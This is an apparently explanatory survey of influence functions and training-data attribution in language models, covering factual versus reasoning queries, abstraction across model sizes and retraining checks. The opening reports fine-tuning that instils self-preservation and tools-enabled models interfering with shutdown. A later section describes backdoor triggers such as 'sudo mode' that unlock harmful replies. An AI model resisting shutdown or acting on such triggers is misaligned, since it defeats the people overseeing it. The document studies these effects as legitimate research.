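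A model can imitate stories and also learn a disposition from them. If it has picked up self-preservation this way, it may show it in situations that the stories never describe. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested a similar case by fine-tuning models on short answers in favour of continued operation. In one version, the answers expressed the model's own stake in continuing, for example because a shutdown would mean losing its unfinished work, while another version gave practical reasons without the personal stake. The researchers tested the models in 36 simulated conversations about events such as shutdown, replacement and migration to a new system. The answers with a personal stake produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour. This shows that such a tendency can spread beyond the training examples, although a fine-tuning set written for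 the purpose teaches it much more directly than a novel about Hal does.

Fine-tuning may have contributed to the original reply too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Grosse and colleagues scored only pretraining documents, so they could not have detected such an effect.

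*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* also warns that a model's choice to keep running does not show a motive to preserve itself. The paper describes recent tests in which some models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues considered sophisticated planning rather implausible for the models of the time, which made imitation the natural explanation. Imitation is a less convincing explanation when a newer model takes action to finish a task than when an early assistant says that it enjoys living.

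## Factual questions compared with reasoning questions

Tracing a single reply cannot show whether the same documents would matter for a similar one. Grosse and colleagues traced too few maths problems to settle this. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues traced 20 questions of each reasoning type. If a model retrieves stored answers, each question should have its own influential documents, but if it has learned a method, the documents that teach the method should help with every question of that type.

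### The questions and the controls

The study used two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues computed EK-FAC influence scores for 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. They took six documents from every training batch, so the sample covers all of pretraining. The answers came from versions of the models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the researchers did not score the fine-tuning data.

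Each model answered 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 controls. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, such as (93, 28) and (74, 47), and these were the same for both models. The rest were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. The factual questions ranged from the height of the tallest mountain to the year in which the Beinecke Library opened, and each model got half of them right.

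The control questions resemble the others but require no calculation or recall. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Another describes a planet called Zog, gives the name and height of its tallest mountain, and asks for both.

The researchers measured the log-probability of the whole answer, including the working. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the negative of the answer's log-probability. For example, if an answer has a log-probability of −20 nats and a document would raise it by 0.2 nats, the document's score is 0.01 per nat.

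### Does influence carry over to similar questions?

Ruis and colleagues took every pair of questions and calculated the correlation between their two sets of 5 million scores. The invented scores below illustrate what such a correlation can show.

| Document | Slope question A | Slope question B | Capital of Belgium | Name for a housefly larva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that calculates slopes | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
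| Textbook page on the slope formula | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| News article about Brussels | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Pest-control page about maggots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| General-knowledge quiz | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Football report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two slope questions have a correlation of 0.93. They involve different points and have different answers, so a document that helps with both must supply something they share, probably the method. The two factual questions have a correlation of only 0.03, because the most useful article for one is useless for the other. The quiz helps with both, perhaps through its question-and-answer format.

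The actual correlations were weaker but followed the same pattern. For the smaller model, the correlation averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. The control question about the slope of −22 had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. For the larger model, the averages were 0.16 for pairs of equation questions and 0.03 for pairs of factual questions.

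For each type of question, Ruis and colleagues also found the highest correlation between any of its questions and an unrelated question. They then counted how many pairs of questions within that type had a higher correlation.

| Question type | Model | Pairs above the highest unrelated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
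| Equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The evidence for a shared method is therefore strongest for slopes and weak for equations. Ruis and colleagues conclude that more superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation between equations.

### What the influential documents contained

For each question, the researchers next looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. They used keyword searches and a larger language model to find candidates, then checked the candidates by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

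Documents containing the answer turned up for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model's questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. For the question about the tallest mountain, the top document was a quiz that contains nearly the same question and its answer. Some documents with answers were in other languages, such as a Portuguese news report about a climber on Everest.

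For the reasoning questions, they found only two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. (The paper gives the smaller model's share as 7.4%, but two out of 40 is 5%.)

The answers might have been missing from the sample, so Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of it. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found at least one of the steps in a document outside the top 500. They found both steps for one more sum, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. Some of these calculations were therefore in the smaller model's training data but had little influence on its answers. For slopes and equations, the search found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is much weaker evidence in those cases.

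A top document may contain a step of the calculation but be influential for another reason. A worksheet on the order of operations includes 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. But it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums, so it probably helped with the general procedure.

For the slope questions, many influential documents gave the method explicitly. The top 100 documents included at least one with the formula or a program for it on 16 of the 20 questions for the smaller model and on all 20 for the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and another was a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was this formula. In all, the researchers found seven different documents with code for the calculation and 13 with equations.

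Code was common among the influential documents for reasoning in general. For the smaller model, text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming, was 50 times as common in the top 50 documents as in the training data. For the larger model, it was 62 times as common. But code was also over-represented among the documents that lowered the probability of the answers, and among the top documents for the reasoning controls. Code clearly has a strong effect on this kind of text, but these results don't show that it teaches a model to reason.

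### The case for a learned method, and its limits

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval. They think the models combine procedural knowledge (how to do something) from documents that carry out similar reasoning. They do not claim that models always reason this way, and accept that a model could still retrieve an answer that appeared often enough in its training data.

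Influence per nat was also usually lower for reasoning than for facts, and varied less from question to question, which suggests that reasoning depends less on particular documents. But influence was also larger and more variable for the controls than for reasoning, even though the controls require no recall because their answers are in the prompt. The difference may therefore be due more to long worked solutions than to reasoning itself.

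The correlations have a similar problem, because they are measured over the whole worked solution, and most of that is standard wording, such as the sentence introducing the slope formula. In the larger model, two slope questions whose answers differed only in the numbers had a correlation of 0.89. In the smaller model, two solutions that used the same formula and reached the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, for the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. These questions share no method, but both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

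The controls only partly rule out this explanation. They share words such as "slope" with the real questions, but their answers contain no calculation, so they lack the long stretches of identical wording. A better test would measure the margin between the right slope and a wrong one while keeping the rest of the wording identical. This would cancel most of the influence on layout.

Relevant documents at the top of a ranking also do not prove that the model has learned the method they contain. Chang and colleagues traced the correct answers to arithmetic word problems in a model that got only 1.6% of such problems right. The top passages were still mostly similar problems and other text with calculations. Training on these passages might help the model, but the model had not learned to solve the problems from them. The models in Ruis and colleagues' study could do their tasks, so the documents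 are a more plausible source of the ability there, but that argument depends on high accuracy.

The two models' scores also had surprisingly little in common, with an average correlation of 0.02 on 36 questions that both answered and 0.03 on the slope questions. Both models could calculate slopes and had slope formulas among their top documents, but the rest of their rankings differed. They may have learned in different ways from the same data, or the scores may be very noisy. For one slope question, the larger model's top document was a page about a lunar eclipse.

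Another limitation, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models might depend on rare documents missing from the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They consider this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were relevant and the sample contained many of the intermediate steps. Their reasoning is convincing for small sums, since calculations such as 5 − 3 = 2 are common, but less so for harder problems, where a model might have seen a particular solution only a few times. The study tested three simple kinds of mathematics, so it does not show how models answer the difficult questions on which memorisation would be most worrying.

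The researchers tested how influential data affects accuracy only in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which required arithmetic. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. This result makes it more plausible that the scores identify useful data, but the experiment did not test where the models learned to calculate slopes.

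### Stating a fact and changing its recall

One would expect the documents that most influence a model's answer to a factual question to be those that state the fact. Ruis and colleagues found such documents for about half of the smaller model's questions, but their sample may have missed others. Chang and colleagues tested this expectation more directly by searching their model's entire training corpus.

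Their queries were sentences to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each query, they retrieved ten passages with BM25 and ten with TrackStar, which compares compressed and normalised gradients. They compared the methods in two ways.

The first was whether a retrieved passage stated the fact, as judged by a separate language model. A hand check found that the model was wrong about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. One summary of the results is the mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. A query scores 1/3, for example, if that passage is ranked third.

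The second was the one-step training test, which measures how much a passage changes the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Queries with the fact stated in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 percentage points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04 percentage points |

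BM25 was best at finding passages that state the facts, and TrackStar was best at finding passages that change the model's predictions. TrackStar's lead is unsurprising, since gradient methods are designed to predict the effect of training on a passage. But the dot product version in the table, a gradient method without TrackStar's normalisation, mostly retrieved long, irrelevant passages and did worse than BM25 on both tests.

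Poor searching does not explain BM25's weaker effect on predictions. In another experiment, the candidates were 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. One training step on a sentence labelled as stating the tested fact raised the correct answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points on average. Sentences retrieved by TrackStar raised it by 0.90 points, although many of them did not state the fact.

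### Why the two come apart

One reason is that a model can make an informed guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia, and the second was a comment on a song by a third Alemayehu. Neither mentions Shumye, but both could strengthen the association between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia or its capital.

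Other passages support a short inference. For a question about the native language of the writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage states that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Still other passages resemble the question only in form. For a question about the origin of Disneyland's name, the top passage states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.

A passage can also make an answer more likely regardless of the question. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English. Across the queries, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar in a small model trained on Wikipedia, where 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things a fact connects, and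 19% named both.

The other main reason is saturation, meaning that a model has little left to learn about a fact it already knows well. Among facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. The share was lower for facts that appeared in 10,000 or more. Some of these very common facts were faulty test items, such as one about a place called simply "City", but Chang and colleagues think saturation also contributed. In the Wikipedia experiment, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by 1.42 percentage points for facts the model had got wrong, and by only 0.69 points for facts it had got right. Like an influence score, the one-step test measures which passages would still help the finished model, and these may not be the passages that taught it the fact.

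Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that TrackStar's top sentences stated the fact more often as the models grew and as training went on. They suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact and less on loose associations. Even on the largest model, however, the labelled sentences had less effect than TrackStar's top sentences.

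### When a recalled fact counts as memorised

A model can sometimes answer a factual question correctly without having memorised the answer. Nobody can work out the year a library opened from general principles, so a model that reliably gives the right year has almost certainly learned it from text. But a model can often guess a person's nationality or native language from their name. If it would also say that an invented man named Alemayehu died in Addis Ababa, its correct answer about where a real man named Shumye died is poor evidence that it has memorised that fact.

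Influential passages can help to separate these cases, because passages that state the fact suggest recall, while those that share only a name with the question suggest a guess. Passages that support the model's answer can also expose faults in the test. The model's answers to 1,592 of the queries were marked wrong, but a top passage supported 28.5% of these answers. Many of the supported answers were also correct. For example, the test's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian", and the model answered "actor".

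Saturation can also lower the influence ranking of passages that state the fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest counting an output as memorised when a document both matches it and is highly influential, a criterion that could therefore miss the facts a model has learned best.

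## Influential documents become more abstract in larger models

Word overlap between an answer and its most influential documents is easier to interpret in a small model than in a large one. Grosse and colleagues traced their queries in four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The top documents tended to share short runs of tokens with the query in the smallest model, whereas in the largest they tended to share its theme, often with few words in common. They call this one of the most consistent patterns they observed.

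### From shared words to shared themes

In the "trade" query, a user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and proposes that it give a very helpful but slightly harmful answer now and a very harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant refuses because the deal would encourage "a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the most influential document is a comment about parody and misinformation that contains the same phrase but has no other obvious connection. For the largest, it is an article about designing objectives for AI agents, with examples such as a cleaning robot that damages the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain. Both the article and the reply are about preventing an AI with a useful job from causing harm, but the article doesn't mention modules or deals.

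In another query, a user claims to have a rare condition that makes sincere text seem false, and asks for a false answer about who is prime minister of Canada. The assistant names Justin Bieber and claims he has made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with ball-in-a-cup. For the smallest model, the 50 most influential documents all contain keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback". The published example is an arguably sarcastic post about the band's Grammy nomination, but Grosse and colleagues note that its influence comes mostly from the shared tokens. The largest model's top 50 include political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters. In one document, neighbouring townships on a Scottish island respond to Brexit with border controls, and one township trades peat to North Korea for kimchi.

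For Natalia's clip problem, the smallest model's example is the legal text about lift clips. The largest model's top document is a solution to a trigonometry problem. Its second document adds up the friends of four girls to show why people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This involves real arithmetic, but it also repeats the word "friends" from Natalia's problem, so some of the overlap in words remains.

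The last example is a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Grosse and colleagues disguised the code by giving its variables names such as A, B and C. The influential document shown for the smallest model repeats those letters. The one shown for the largest model is a binary search in a different programming language, Java, with ordinary variable names such as "left" and "right". However, the Java program ranked third, below two documents containing more loosely related code, including a sorting program. The smallest model's top 100 also contained real code, so the models differ in degree.

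Queries about simple facts are an exception. For the query "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the example documents for both the smallest and the largest model state the fact. Grosse and colleagues report that for such queries the top 100 documents often contain the necessary information at every model size. A document that states a fact usually uses the same words as the query, so these queries can't show whether a model responds to the words or to their meaning. Chang and colleagues found that the top sentences for factual questions stated the fact more often as models grew. "More relevant" may therefore describe the overall trend better than "more abstract".

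### Documents in another language

Translating a query removes nearly all the words it shares with a document but keeps the meaning. Grosse and colleagues translated two English queries, the shutdown conversation and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", into Korean and Turkish. For each model, they took the ten most influential English documents for each original query and calculated the influence of the same documents on the translations.

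In the smallest model, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence rose gradually with model size.

For the shutdown query, the smallest model's result adds little to the earlier examples, because its top English documents mostly shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query, and those phrases disappear in translation. The result for water is more informative, because even the smallest model's top documents for a simple fact probably state that fact. Seeing the fact in English apparently did little to help that model complete the sentence in Korean.

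One possible reason is that the smallest model was too weak in Korean and Turkish for any English text to help. If so, the experiment measures the models' skill in those languages as much as their use of abstract ideas. It also covers only two queries and ten documents per model.

### The effect of word order

Even the largest model's influence patterns depended heavily on word order. Grosse and colleagues noticed this with the query "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington". The influential documents consistently mentioned the office before the name.

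To test this, the researchers wrote sentences about invented things, so that the model could not already know the answers. In one query, the prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion was "Zorald Pfaff". They then scored many versions of this statement, none of which had been in the training data.

Rewording the statement made little difference to its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the office. Removing the name cut the influence to near zero, and putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced it sharply. The small influence that remained did not change when the researchers deleted the office from the reversed sentence, so it came from the name alone, and the link between Pfaff and the presidency contributed essentially nothing. The pattern was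 the same for gleem, an invented substance composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

Influence scores for translation also depended on which language came first. One query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of the top 100 documents also had English first and Mandarin second. Grosse and colleagues say that swapping the two languages reduced the scores by at least a factor of ten, but the one example they print shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence probably did not come from translation. The trend was the same at the other model sizes, so larger models were also sensitive to the order.

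Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's layers. The lower layers begin to process the words the model has already read, and the upper layers work out the details of the next word. To answer the question about Astrobia, the lower layers have to represent the office and the upper layers have to predict "Zorald Pfaff". Training on the reversed sentence adjusts how the lower layers represent Pfaff and how the upper layers predict the office. Different layers don't share parameters, so learning one direction does not directly improve the other. The experiments did not test this hypothesis separately.

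The researchers also warn that the result concerns influence functions and may not hold for a full training run. A model might still learn to use facts in both directions through larger changes that the scores do not capture.

A low score for a reversed statement is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing from it. The model could have learned the fact partly from a biography that begins "George Washington was the first President", even if that biography ranks low for the query. BM25 ignores word order, so a BM25 search over the same documents can find such statements with little compute.

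### How well the examples support the trend

Grosse and colleagues read the documents and published examples, mostly from the smallest and largest models, but did not measure abstraction. They chose some of the examples, such as the Java program that ranked third, because they found them interesting. A stronger test would count how many of the top 100 documents share a phrase with the query at each of the four model sizes. Their description of the top 50 documents for the Bieber reply comes closest to this.

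The filter may also have affected the comparison, because it removes documents whose influence is concentrated on a few tokens. A document that matches the query only in the phrase "race to the bottom" is more likely to be removed than one that discusses AI safety throughout. If the filter removed more of these phrase-only matches for the largest model, it would have made that model's list look more abstract than it was. The crowdworkers' summaries could be used to check this on a small scale, because they cover the unfiltered lists for several queries and mark the documents that failed the filter.

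Searching only part of the corpus could have a similar effect. Suppose a larger model needs fewer repetitions to store a passage, and so relies more on rare documents. A sample would miss most of these documents, leaving texts with a similar theme at the top of the list. The smallest model would rely on more common documents, which the sample would be more likely to include.

To save memory when computing scores for the largest model, Grosse and colleagues also split the curvature matrices within each layer into two blocks and ignored the connections between them. This extra approximation slightly reduced accuracy when they tried it on the smallest model. Approximation error might explain some of the irrelevant documents in the lists, but random errors would be unlikely to fill a top-50 list with satire.

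A further possibility is that larger models have less left to learn about common phrases. The table gives the scores of the published examples.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| Bieber as prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| Natalia's clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| Disguised binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| Measuring inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |

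Scores from different models are hard to compare, but all five are lower for the largest model. To see how this could change a ranking, suppose that after "race to the", a small model gives "bottom" a probability of 0.60 and a large model gives it 0.95. Learning the phrase perfectly could raise the log-probability of "bottom" by 0.51 in the small model but by only 0.05 in the large one. Suppose also that an article on AI safety would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 0.10 in both models. The article could then rank below documents containing the phrase for the small model but above them for the large one.

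The ranking would then become more thematic because shared phrases had less influence, not because larger models used themes more. The translation experiment suggests this is not the whole explanation, because the influence of the English documents on the Korean and Turkish queries increased with model size.

### Evidence from later studies

No published study appears to have repeated the four-model comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. The later evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from models much smaller than the smallest Anthropic model in that comparison.

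Laura Ruis and colleagues compared models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that documents teaching a method were influential at both sizes. This fits the trend but is a weak test of it, because their smaller model was already larger than Anthropic's 6.4-billion-parameter model, and their model sizes differed by a factor of 5, compared with 64 in the Anthropic study.

Dai and colleagues found that even models with 67 million parameters can draw on text that shares few words with the query. Their queries were pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". They excluded training sentences that contained the grammatical pattern and studied the 60,000 most influential of the rest. By BM25, these sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in wording to the queries as random sentences of the same length and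 similar word frequency. Later retraining confirmed that the influential sentences mattered.

The choice of measurement may partly explain why these results differ from Anthropic's. Dai and colleagues combined hundreds of sentence pairs for each grammatical pattern and measured the model's preference for the correct sentence. The pairs use many different words, so the influence of any one word largely averages out. Grosse and colleagues traced the log-probability of a single reply, which depends on every phrase in the reply. Small models may therefore learn abstract patterns that are hard to see when a researcher traces one answer at a time.

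Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and saw a shift towards related text for one of four grammatical patterns. For "The boy hurt himself", the influential sentences in the smaller experiments more often contained a word like "himself", while more of those in the larger experiments were related sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee". The other three patterns changed only modestly. The researchers consider this consistent with the Anthropic finding, but they used one type of model and one random seed. They also increased both training data and model size in the largest experiments, so they can't separate the two effects.

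Other evidence suggests that influential documents change less with model size. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods rank documents by gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or shared words. Agreement between these approaches was low and depended on the task, but was consistent across model families and sizes. If gradient rankings relied steadily less on shared words as models grew, their agreement with word-based rankings should have fallen. But this study covers fine-tuning data, and two of its three kinds of comparison concern the whole training set, so it could miss a change confined to the top documents.

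*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of data contribute most at different stages of training, and reports broadly consistent results across several Pythia models. Its results do not show whether the documents that influence a particular answer become more abstract in larger models.

### Can data have consistent effects across model sizes?

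Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report the result that seems to conflict most directly with greater abstraction in larger models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, they trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared the models' losses on six tests. Six of the datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from methods for selecting useful data.

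Datasets that were good for small models were generally good for the largest one too. This held even for models with 57 million parameters, which were trained with 1/175 as much computation as the largest. It also held on some tests where the small models did no better than random guessing. The agreement was weaker for the 40-million-parameter models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of question answering.

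These results are compatible with the Anthropic finding, because a dataset can affect small and large models similarly even when different documents within it influence each model most. Suppose one dataset contains more pop-music news and more political satire than another. Training on it could make the reply about Bieber more likely, and so lower the loss on that reply, in both a small and a large model. The small model might benefit mostly from articles that mention Nickelback and the large one mostly from the satire, so their lists of most influential documents would have little in common.

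The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was also slightly smaller than the smallest model in the Anthropic study, so their results don't cover the sizes at which Grosse and colleagues saw the change.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared the influence of individual training examples in image classifiers. They tested how well scores from small networks predicted the results of training the largest network on different subsets of the images. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 with scores from the largest network itself and 0.19 with scores from networks a thousand times smaller. The small networks were therefore nearly as useful for this purpose, but neither set of scores was very accurate, and with correlations this low the two sets of predictions could be almost unrelated to each other. In the paper's examples, however, the most helpful images overlapped considerably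 between network sizes.

A small model can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a large one when choosing training data. Using a small model to explain a large model's reply is riskier, because the explanation depends on which documents rank as most influential.

### What this means for word overlap as a criterion

If the top documents for an answer share hardly any phrases with it, the search may have missed the text that most influenced the answer. Low overlap is weaker evidence of this in a large model, where it is common even when the search has worked well, than in a small model, whose top documents usually share phrases with the query.

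As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher initially thinks the search is equally likely to have found or missed the main source. In the small model, little overlap occurs in 60% of searches that missed the source and 10% of those that found it. Seeing little overlap then raises the probability that the search missed the source from 50% to 86%. If the figures for the large model are 80% and 50%, the probability rises only to 62%.

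Famous quotations and simple facts should be treated separately, because their most influential documents contained the relevant text at every model size. If a large model recites a long passage exactly and none of the top documents contains it, the most likely explanation is still that the search missed the source.

Influence across languages also makes memorisation harder to detect. A Turkish translation of a test question and its answer might help a large model answer the English version, but an English word search would not find the translation. Someone checking whether a test has leaked into the training data would need to search for translations as well.

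Shared themes are also harder to judge objectively than shared phrases. Anyone can check whether a document contains "race to the bottom", but readers may disagree on whether a story about a man dying of thirst has the same theme as an assistant's objection to being shut down. Grosse and colleagues connect the two through the desire to survive, but the crowdworkers' summaries showed how easily readers find such connections. In a fairer test, readers would rate a mix of top documents and random ones without knowing which were which.

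Dai and colleagues measured abstract similarity in grammar without relying on readers' impressions. They used rules that listed the structural features of each grammatical pattern, and counted how many of those features each sentence had. The influential sentences had at least some of the features at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. A similar test for the shutdown reply would require researchers to define what counts as self-preservation in a text before looking at any scores.

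## Checking influence scores by retraining

A list of influential documents can look convincing even if the model would have behaved the same way without them. The most direct check is a retraining test, in which researchers train a new model without the highest-scoring documents and compare its behaviour with the original model's.

A drop in the pass rate after retraining without high-scoring sentences means little unless it is compared with the drop after removing the same number of random sentences. Suppose a model passes 80% of a set of test items, and a new model trained without 60,000 high-scoring sentences passes 70%. If a model trained without 60,000 random sentences passes 77%, then choosing sentences by their scores accounts for only seven of the ten points lost. The other three come from having less training data or from chance.

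The random sentences should also resemble the high-scoring ones in ways unrelated to the behaviour. If high-scoring sentences tend to be long, removing them takes away more text than removing the same number of random ones. In their study of grammar, Dai and colleagues therefore matched each influential sentence with a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency.

Another control is to remove the sentences that BM25, a keyword search method, ranks highest for the test items. If this hurts test performance as much as removing the sentences with the highest influence scores, a keyword search would have found the important sentences without computing any gradients.

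Researchers should use one set of test items to choose the documents and another to measure the effect, because the chosen documents might matter only for the items used to choose them. They should also repeat the experiment with several random seeds, because two models trained on the same data with different seeds can behave differently. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents.

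### The linear datamodelling score

Removing the top documents tests only one end of the ranking. The linear datamodelling score, or LDS, tests the scores of the whole training set. *TRAK* (2023) introduced it together with the attribution method of the same name. *dattri* (2024), a paper about a software library for data attribution, and Bae and colleagues, who used the LDS to test SOURCE, describe essentially the same procedure:

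1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and average their measurements for the query.
3. Predict the measurement for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the documents in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over many queries.

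For one query q, the LDS is the rank correlation, across the subsets S, between Σ τᵢ(q) and F(S). Here Σ τᵢ(q) is the sum of the influence scores of the documents i in S, and F(S) is the average measurement after training on S. The LDS is 1 if the scores put all the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

Suppose six documents have the scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1, D = 0, E = −1 and F = −2, where a positive score means the document makes the answer more likely. The researchers train on five subsets of three documents each.

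| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 6 | 1 | −1.2 | 2 |
| A, C, E | 4 | 2 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B, C, D | 3 | 3 | −1.6 | 3 |
| B, D, F | 0 | 4 | −2.4 | 5 |
| D, E, F | −3 | 5 | −2.1 | 4 |

Four of the five subsets differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.80.

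Researchers have to train one model for each combination of subset and seed, so 100 subsets and five seeds require 500 models. They can reuse these models for every query and every attribution method.

Real scores are usually much lower than 0.80. *TRAK* reports an LDS of 0.27 for its own method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.42 on QNLI, a language task about whether a sentence answers a question. Koh and Liang's version of influence functions scored 0.04 and 0.11. TRAK had an advantage because it combined 20 trained models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on QNLI, while the influence functions used one. The comparison also predates the use of EK-FAC on language models. The correlations that Quirke and colleagues found for GPT-2 are of a similar kind.

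The top of a ranking may be right even when the LDS is low. Two random halves of a corpus differ in a huge number of documents, most of which have unremarkable scores. Someone reading the ranking sees only the extreme scores, which may be more accurate than the rest, as they were in Basu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.

### A negative result on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training LoRA adapters on small datasets. They chose the datasets so that every test reply had an obvious group of relevant training examples.

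The researchers tested three influence methods: the gradient dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA. They compared these methods with RepSim, which doesn't use gradients and instead compares the model's activations at the end of each text.

In one task, the training data mixed 20 harmful examples, such as instructions for identity theft, with harmless ones. With 230 harmless examples, fine-tuning raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 0.24% to about 90%. A good attribution method should trace these replies to the 20 harmful examples.

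Another task used test questions in several categories, such as five emotions or ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and the relevant examples were those in the same category as the question. In the last task, the model learned from its training data to give harmful replies when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", and the relevant examples contained the same trigger. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was relevant.

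| Task | Three influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 80 | 29–53% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| Emotions | 27–33% | 89% |
| Changes to the grammar of a sentence | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% |
| One trigger | 72–73% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 26–43% | 100% |

On that task the influence methods did worse than chance, since picking one of the 250 examples at random would find a harmful one 8% of the time. For a reply about insider trading, DataInf's top example was about recycling paper, and the other two influence methods ranked a simple explanation of linear regression first. RepSim ranked the instructions for identity theft first.

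RepSim's advantage was smaller further down the ranking. With Llama 2, only 51% of its 20 highest-ranked examples out of 250 were harmful, and with Mistral only 16% were. For the influence methods, the share was 10–14%.

#### The proposed causes

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. The first is that a LoRA model's loss is nearly flat in most directions, so the inverse of its damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The curvature correction would then do almost nothing, which fits the similar results of LiSSA and the dot product.

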